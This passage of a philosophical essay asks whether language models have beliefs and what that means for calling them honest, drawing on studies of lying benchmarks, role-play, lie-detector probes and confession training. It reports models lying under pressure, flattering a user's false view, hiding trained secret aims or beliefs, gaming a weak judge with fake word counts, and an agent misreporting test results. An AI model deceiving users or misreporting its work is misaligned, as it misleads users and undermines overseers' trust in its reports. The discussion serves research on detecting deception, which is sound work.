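Simon Blackburn, a British philosopher, drops the guarantee of success and asks only what explains success when it isn't an accident. He starts with the parts of a thought. Roughly, part of a thought refers to a thing if, when actions based on thoughts containing that part succeed, they typically do so partly because of something about that thing. This condition concerns only successful actions, so failures caused by glue no longer matter.

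Blackburn's test is more favorable to base models. Suppose that a feature inside a model helps it to predict text about Canberra. The model's predictions succeed partly because Australia's parliament meets in Canberra, which is why people write that it does. So the feature might refer to the city. However, the predictions also succeed because of how people use the word "Canberra", and the test gives us no way to choose between these two parts of the explanation. González de Prado Salas has a similar worry about a bird that catches an insect. One person might explain the bird's success by the insect's path and another by the state of the air, depending on what interests them.

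Even if the feature refers to the city, success semantics has more trouble with whole claims. A model that predicts a 1975 textbook's claim that stress causes most ulcers succeeds, and not by accident, although the claim is false. Blackburn holds that this kind of success requires truth. The model's state would be a counterexample to his principle if it were a belief about what causes ulcers, but it fits the principle if it is about what textbooks say.

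Nanay weakens the principle. He claims only that being correct makes success more likely, and he applies this only to the states that immediately guide an action, such as the one that aims a hand at an apple. He argues that these states aren't beliefs, using a demonstration found in science museums. Visitors put on goggles that shift everything they see to the left, then throw a basketball at a basket. They miss at first and gradually adapt. When they take off the goggles, they miss again until they readjust. Nanay argues that their beliefs about where the basket is stay the same while their aim improves, so something other than a belief must be guiding the throw. Correct aim also makes success more likely whatever else the thrower believes, which removes the difficulty about other false beliefs.

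In a language model, the nearest equivalent to the states Nanay's theory covers is whatever state finally settles the next token. N affects the output only in combination with many other states, so the theory doesn't apply to it. The theory doesn't apply to Ruth's belief about the bridge either. Because it isn't about beliefs, it can't count against the view that language models have them.

One could still apply his idea about probability more widely. Suppose "Canberra" would come next 70 per cent of the time if Canberra were the capital and 1 per cent of the time if it weren't. Canberra's being the capital would then make the forecast far more likely to succeed, though it wouldn't guarantee success. On this version, the forecast could be about Australia after all.

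Too many other conditions pass the same test. González de Prado Salas describes a frog that shoots its tongue at a fly. The frog is more likely to succeed if the fly is exactly where the frog is aiming. But it is also more likely to succeed if the fly is slightly to the right than if the fly is somewhere else in the universe, since a gust of wind might push the tongue that way. And if the frog lives in the northern hemisphere, it is more likely to succeed if the fly is in that hemisphere too.

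The rule of choosing whichever condition most raises the chance of success doesn't work for the frog, because it would make the frog's state partly about the absence of wind and falling leaves. For the forecast, the rule selects the condition that "Canberra" comes next, which makes success certain. The weaker versions allow a base model's states to be about the world, but give no reason to prefer that interpretation to one about text.

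Peter Godfrey-Smith objects instead that a theory that defines content in terms of success can't then use content to explain success. That would be like saying that a pill puts people to sleep because it has the power to do so. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* defends theories such as Ramsey's and Blackburn's against this charge, and argues that content can explain success only if the two are linked in this way. At least in the case of N, the explanation isn't empty, because once we have used the repair and the warning test to find out what N is about, we can predict that the agent will also count the customers correctly.

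### The Weather Watchers

Perhaps the mistake is to connect belief with action. In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the weather. They see clouds gathering, expect rain and hope for sunshine. But they have no disposition to act at all, unlike paralysed people who would act if their muscles worked.

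If there could be creatures that have beliefs and desires but don't act, then success semantics is false as a general theory, and a base model's lack of action would be much weaker evidence that it has no beliefs.

One reply is that we can conceive of the Weather Watchers only by starting from our own case. We picture ourselves looking at a dark cloud, with beliefs we formed over years of fetching umbrellas and bringing in the washing, and then we take away the movement. Describing the Watchers as expecting rain assumes the content that a theory is supposed to explain. Nothing a Watcher does could settle whether its state is an expectation of rain or just of a darker sky.

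Strawson's supporters can answer that experience settles it, since rain looks and feels different from a dark sky. They can add that we use our own case to imagine almost any other mind, often correctly. The reply therefore shows that being able to picture the Weather Watchers is weak evidence that they are possible, since we may be picturing more than the description allows. It doesn't show that they are impossible.

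A defender of success semantics might try to include them. Dokic and Engel stress that the principle concerns the actions a belief would lead to, and not just those it does lead to, so we could ask what a Watcher would do if it had legs. But whoever connected the legs could make the Watcher run for shelter when it expected rain, or make it dance. Developers make a similar choice when they turn a base model into an agent. They could train it to use what it has stored about burns to treat patients or to write convincing folk remedies. The actions that a base model's states would guide depend heavily on training it hasn't had yet, so we can learn little from those actions about what the states are about now.

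The Weather Watchers example also gives less support than it seems to for the claim that base models have beliefs. Strawson's readers accept that the Watchers have beliefs because he describes what they experience. Schwitzgebel, who uses the same example in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, thinks that if a creature has the right experiences, and something such as paralysis excuses its lack of behaviour, most people will be willing to say that it believes. Whether a base model experiences anything is at best an open question, so the example may remove one argument against its having beliefs without providing an argument in favour.

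### Verdicts from other theories

Goldstein and Levinstein reviewed the main theories of mental representation and concluded that language models satisfy each of them. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, discuss much of the same material more cautiously. The table combines their conclusions with the implications of Papineau's theory, which has a success condition, and Schwitzgebel's, which doesn't.

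| Theory | What it requires | Do models represent the world? | Do they have beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | States that carry information about the world and affect what the system does | Yes | Left open |
| Structural | Relations among states that match relations among things, and that the system relies on | Yes in board games, disputed elsewhere | Left open |
| Teleosemantic | States that selection or learning has given the function of tracking something | Disputed for base models, more plausible after further training | Left open |
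| Teleosemantic with a success condition | States whose function is to guide actions that satisfy desires | Not base models, possibly agents | Same answer |
| Interpretationist | Behaviour that beliefs and desires explain best | No separate test | Disputed |
| Superficialist | The outward behaviour and inner experience typical of a believer | No separate test | Not fully, unless they are conscious |

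Experiments that probe and edit activations provide good evidence that models meet the informational requirement. But a theory based on information alone has trouble explaining mistakes. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog whose neural state usually responds to flies and sometimes to bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee", so responding to a bee is never a mistake.

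For the structural requirement, Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick on GPT-3, a model trained only on text. Patel and Pavlick showed it small grids of zeros containing a single 1 and told it which direction the 1 lay in. After seeing examples only for north and east, it could also identify south and west, so it must already have had the directions arranged in something like the right pattern. But the same pattern can fit several things, as noughts and crosses has the same structure as a game of picking three numbers that add up to 15, so some other condition is also needed to determine what a state is about.

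The surveys disagree most about teleosemantic theories, which define content by function. Goldstein and Levinstein think training gives states a function much as evolution does. Millière and Buckner reply that prediction seems the wrong kind of task to give states a function that concerns the world, though they note the argument that later training can do so.

Papineau's theory belongs to this family, but he thinks function alone isn't enough. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, a chapter of his 1993 book, he considers people who are about to fight. Natural selection may have disposed them to believe that they won't get hurt, because those who believe it don't flinch. The belief is then useful even when it is false. If its truth condition were just the circumstances in which selection favoured it, the belief would count as true of many people who went on to be injured. Papineau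 answers that preventing a flinch is a special purpose, and that the normal purpose of a belief is to help satisfy the believer's desires. Someone who wants above all to avoid getting hurt will get what he wants only if the belief is true.

If we read a base model's state about ulcers as a belief about ulcers, it is also useful when it is false. But the model has no desire to cure anyone, so it has no second purpose that could make the state a mistake. An agent might have such a purpose. Papineau allows that individual learning can create purposes just as evolution can, so training could in principle give an agent both desires and beliefs.

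Interpretationists don't look for a separate kind of internal representation. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive by this standard, because a model's answers may be too unstable for goals to explain them. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose argument Millière and Buckner report, are far more confident. They argue that people literally say chatbots answer questions, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions, so if we are justified in saying that chatbots answer questions, we are justified in accepting that they have beliefs and intentions. This argument relies heavily on ordinary speech, and people also say that a calculator gives them the answer without concluding that it has intentions.

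Schwitzgebel compares believing something to being an extravert, which depends on how a person tends to act and feel, whatever is going on in the brain. Because he includes conscious experience, he would count an unconscious chatbot as at most a partial case. He suggests the word "belief*", with an asterisk, for the same pattern without the experience. A model believes* something if it:

- says so when asked, and relies on it in related answers;
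- rarely contradicts it, and draws the obvious conclusions from it;
- sticks to it until it gets evidence against it.

In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then counted along the row and corrected itself to cobalt in the same reply. He concluded that models of that time lacked beliefs* about many such matters, though their answers were very stable on common facts such as the capital of France. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones he tried, and they presumably have more beliefs*. But greater ability alone wouldn't give a base model a belief* about burns, because a better predictor would still recommend cool water in the textbook and goose fat in the novel.

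Several of these theories allow that a system can represent the world without believing anything. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that nearly every account of belief combines internal representations with dispositions to act, and they find good evidence only of the representations. Similarly, Millière and Buckner describe more recent work by Butlin, who argues that a system can be an agent but lack desires in the full sense if its designers set its goals and it never learns to combine them into a coherent whole.

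Giving up success semantics would therefore make it easier to say that a base model represents Canberra, but most of the alternatives would still require more before calling that representation a belief. The choice of theory matters more for an agent. The obstacle problem makes the content of an agent's states uncertain, but it does the same for people. An interpretationist could attribute beliefs to the agent based on its work alone, while Schwitzgebel would first want to know whether it is conscious.

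## What follows for calling a model honest or dishonest?

People call chatbots honest, or accuse them of lying, without first choosing a theory of belief. But whether a speaker is honest or lying depends on whether she says what she believes. AI researchers usually call an answer truthful if it is true, whatever the speaker believes.

Someone who sincerely repeats a false report is honest but not truthful. A person can also lie by saying something true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) retells a story by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a prisoner believes that his comrade is hiding with cousins, but tells his interrogators that the man is in the cemetery. By bad luck, the comrade is there.

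On the traditional definition, a liar tells someone else something she believes to be false and intends that person to believe it. *Lying and Deception* notes that several philosophers have argued the intention to deceive isn't necessary. Others keep the intention but also count misleading truths as lies. Both versions still require a speaker with beliefs, since nobody can set out to deceive someone without taking something to be false.

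### One false answer, three verdicts

Suppose a user tells a chat model that stress gave her a stomach ulcer, and asks whether stress is the usual cause. The model answers that it is. When people ask without stating a view, the same model names a bacterium and painkillers, so it has some internal state, U, that normally leads to the correct answer. Whether it lied to this user depends on what U and its other states are about:

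| What the states are about | Content of U | Why the model agreed with the user | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | Most ulcers come from a bacterium or painkillers | It wanted her to believe something it took to be false | A lie |
| Likely text | Informed writers name a bacterium or painkillers | Replies in conversations like this one usually agree | A false answer, but a good forecast |
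| What users will accept | Users with no stated view accept the bacterium | This user will accept stress | A false answer, but a good judgement of the user |

If the model's states are about likely text, it has no belief about ulcers for its answer to contradict. If they are about what users will accept, the answer is flattery, and perhaps manipulation, but not a lie about ulcers. The model might be lying, however, if the user asks whether it is just agreeing with her and it says no, because that denial contradicts a state it does have.

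Training a chat model on human approval doesn't by itself rule out a lie about ulcers. Like a human flatterer, the model could have a belief about the facts as well as one about what will please. If success semantics is right, however, a base model's states are about text, so it can be neither honest nor dishonest, even when its output is misleading.

### Asking with and without pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, designed a test of honesty that doesn't depend on how much a model knows. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as what the US poverty rate was in 2020. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate it. Neutral prompts separately ask about the same proposition three times, with two indirect questions added if the answer is yes or no. Another model then works out which answer each reply commits to. If the neutral replies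 agree, they count as the model's belief, B. With S for what the model states under pressure and T for the truth, the scoring is:

$$S \neq B:\ \text{a lie} \qquad\qquad B \neq T:\ \text{an inaccurate belief}$$

A model that blamed stress for ulcers in every reply would be inaccurate but honest. Evasive replies don't count as lies, and neither do replies from a model whose neutral answers conflict.

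*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six forms the pressure takes. For example, some prompts ask the model to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or stand by a falsehood it has already told.

Among ten leading chat models of early 2025, the share of lies ran from 27 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for xAI's Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The lower honesty scores may be partly due to the scoring method, because only a model that gives consistent neutral answers can be scored as lying, and larger models do so more often.

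MASK assumes that a consistent answer given without pressure is the model's belief, and that the model still holds that belief when the prompt changes. Ren and colleagues accept that a model with no beliefs couldn't lie, and they use consistency as a working substitute for a theory of belief. They also build the intention to mislead into the scenarios and don't check whether the model has it.

But a neutral question is also a context. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a model can base its answer on anything in the prompt or missing from it, so no prompt can reveal what the model thinks independently of the conversation. If a model's states are about likely text, its neutral and pressured answers may both be good forecasts of the text in different conversations, and MASK will still record a lie.

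### Role-play and changed beliefs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a contradiction between two answers can have other explanations. In one MASK example, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who guards documents under the White House and knows of an incident there. The President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, and also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would score this reply as dishonest, but Gemini may have been playing a part, as an actor does when speaking false lines without deceiving anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the writer of such a prompt probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher.

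A prompt may also change what a model takes to be true. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, Gemini was hard to talk out of this claim. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, it almost always called itself Gemini again when invited to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues think the Qwen prompt really changed the model's belief about itself, in which case its false statement was honest.

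Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for this difference inside models. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters such as Darwin, and used truth probes to score false claims the character would have accepted, for example that light travels through an aether. They set the scale so that a typical false sentence scores 0 and a typical true one 1. They also tested whether the model stood by a claim when challenged and whether it later reasoned from the claim.

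| Further training | Rise in the probe's score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| A fuller method, including the character's descriptions of itself | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |

Two models can state the same false claim but rely on it to very different degrees. The reasoning test is better evidence of belief than the probe, which may track how likely a sentence is to appear, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge.

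von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count role-play as lying by definition. For them, a model lies whenever it contradicts what its ordinary assistant character consistently says, even if it is playing a flat-earther on request. Their reason is practical. A user reads the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to flag, but it takes the assistant's belief to be the model's own, and it would convict an actor.

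### Lie detectors

von Klinski and colleagues then tested whether existing probes could detect lies in this sense. They report the chance that a probe ranks a true answer above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing. Most of the older probes did well, scoring from 0.86 to 0.94, when the true answers came from the assistant and the false ones from characters such as a medieval physician. But a probe could get those cases right just by noticing the instruction to play a character. When the researchers put both answers after the same instruction, one probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

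Another test asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and compared "(13)" with "[11]". All but one of the older probes tended to rate answers like "[11]" as more truthful, and the exception gave reversed results elsewhere. The probes that preferred such answers had apparently learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions, as true answers in their training data usually did. A new probe, trained on examples that separate truth from instruction-following, scored 0.98 with the characters. Using any such probe means assuming that one internal signal marks what the model takes to be true, whatever it is doing at the time.

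Testing a lie detector also requires real lies. A model trained to answer that the sky is green may not be lying, because it might have come to believe the answer or might have acquired a reflex. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or conceal things, and found little evidence that most of them believed something contrary to what they said. They therefore trained thirteen models whose hidden beliefs appear in their written reasoning.

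One of these models believes that the user is a woman. When it translates a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French for her, it chooses the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". But when asked directly whether the user is male or female, it replies that it has no information. Success semantics gives good grounds for calling that reply a lie, because the state the model denies having also guides how it does other tasks. On unfamiliar tasks where the user's gender mattered, the models built on Qwen 3.6 27B used the hidden belief 78 per cent of the time.

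Detectors that had worked on models told to lie did much worse on these models. Each score below is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so a score of 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
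| Replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A judge model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie, but this overstates its ability, because the researchers had kept only cases where the belief was visible in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues recognise that such testing is circular, since certifying that a test case is a lie already requires some way of finding out what the model believes. They think detectors may help in a wider audit, but that current ones can't support confident claims about a model's beliefs.

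A detector can succeed without examining the model's beliefs. In July 2026, the research group EleutherAI took part in a contest in which 19 teams built lie detectors. The organisers defined a lie much as MASK does, by comparing a statement with what the model consistently says without pressure, and didn't require an intention to mislead. EleutherAI objects that this definition would count a model as lying even if it announces that it will give a deceptive answer "for the purpose of this exercise" and then says Ankara is in Luxembourg.

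EleutherAI's best method without access to the suspect model's internals had a small second model answer the question itself, then judge the suspect's reply. It scored 0.93 on the ranking measure, and adding internal signals raised this only to 0.95. In a further experiment that helps explain why, the researchers paired 60 questions the suspect always answered correctly and 60 it always got wrong with the same reply, that it didn't know the answer. The replies contained no clues, yet judge models distinguished the false denials from the true ones with scores between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether a judge could answer the question itself predicted which denials were false even better, at 0.82.

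Using such judges assumes that the model being judged knows roughly what they know. This assumption works for general knowledge, since models learn from much the same text, but not for a belief that only one model has, such as one about its hidden aim.

### Training models to confess

Another approach is to train models to report their own misconduct. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 to make mistakes on simple factual questions and admit them when asked. They then gave it longer tasks with a second aim and told it to keep that aim secret. Before the training it never admitted to having a secret aim, but afterwards it nearly always did, and it rarely confessed to one it didn't have. It still pursued the secret aims as successfully as before.

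The method assumes that a model's habit of admitting errors extends to whatever state represents the model's aim. In these tests the prompt stated the aim, so the researchers could check a confession against it without a theory of belief. A model that had acquired its aim in training would have no such text to report, and might have no state that represents the aim as its own.

OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty separately. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to follow each answer with a confession, which earns its own reward and can't reduce the reward for the answer. One task required sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words. The model learned to fool a weak judge by writing "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. The judge got worse at catching these failures during training, but the confessions, which the same judge scored, became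 almost perfectly accurate.

This looks like training on approval again, because a confession succeeds when the judge accepts it. Barak and colleagues argue that the truth is the easiest thing to get accepted. Even if a false confession would fool the judge half the time, an honest one gets a higher reward on average as long as the judge can verify it more than half the time, and a model that has cheated can show exactly how. Using confessions as a measure therefore assumes that the model has an accurate state about what it did and can draw on it. The confessions were less reliable when the model had failed through confusion, which fits this assumption, since a confused model has no correct account of its failure to give.

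### Which standard?

One could give up on honesty and require only that a model's statements be true. Smith and colleagues mention a similar option, detecting false statements regardless of what the model believes, and think it might be practical. It suits the user with the ulcer, who needs the right answer and doesn't need a theory of content. But it doesn't distinguish mistakes from deception. Suppose a coding agent reports that a program passed its tests when it failed them. If the agent misread a log, the error may not recur, but if it was hiding the failure, its other reports are suspect too. The standard also allows statements that are true but misleading. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her former boyfriend that week. She replies that he has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him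 the night before.

Consistency across contexts is a better working standard for developers. A model that gives one cause of ulcers to people with no stated view and another to people who have made up their minds has a fault, whatever its states are about, and anyone who can send it questions can find that fault. But a model that deceives consistently would meet this standard. If training taught a model to deny its aim in every conversation, all its denials would agree, and MASK would record them as its belief. Asking Cooney and colleagues' model about the user's gender many times would mostly produce the same denial, although the model's French revealed what the denial concealed.

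That points to a third standard, which reserves "honest" and "dishonest" for models whose estimates have been shown to guide what they do. This standard follows most directly from success semantics, but it is hard to meet because researchers have run the relevant tests on few models and few beliefs. It could also give companies an excuse. A company whose chatbot misled customers might reply that nobody has shown the chatbot to have beliefs, so it can't have lied. This defence would be harder to rebut for models that are harder to examine.

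A company can't answer misled customers by saying that its model has no beliefs, because deception doesn't require belief. Smith and colleagues give the examples of a stick insect, whose body misleads predators, and an opossum that plays dead by instinct. A fuel gauge that reads "full" when the tank is empty has no beliefs either, and its maker is still responsible for it. A company that denies its model has beliefs must also stop advertising the model as honest. The same defence is more harmful in a safety investigation, where waiting for proof of belief could mean ignoring a model that is concealing something. Investigators can act on a suspicion of lying well before they can prove it, as they do with people.

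The user with the ulcer can therefore complain that the answer was false without anyone settling what U is about, and the developer can fix the inconsistency. Calling the answer a lie takes more evidence. Suppose the same model, working as an agent in her clinic, told her that stress was to blame while it ordered a breath test for the bacterium. It would probably be right to call that answer a lie, because the model would be acting on a claim it had denied to her.
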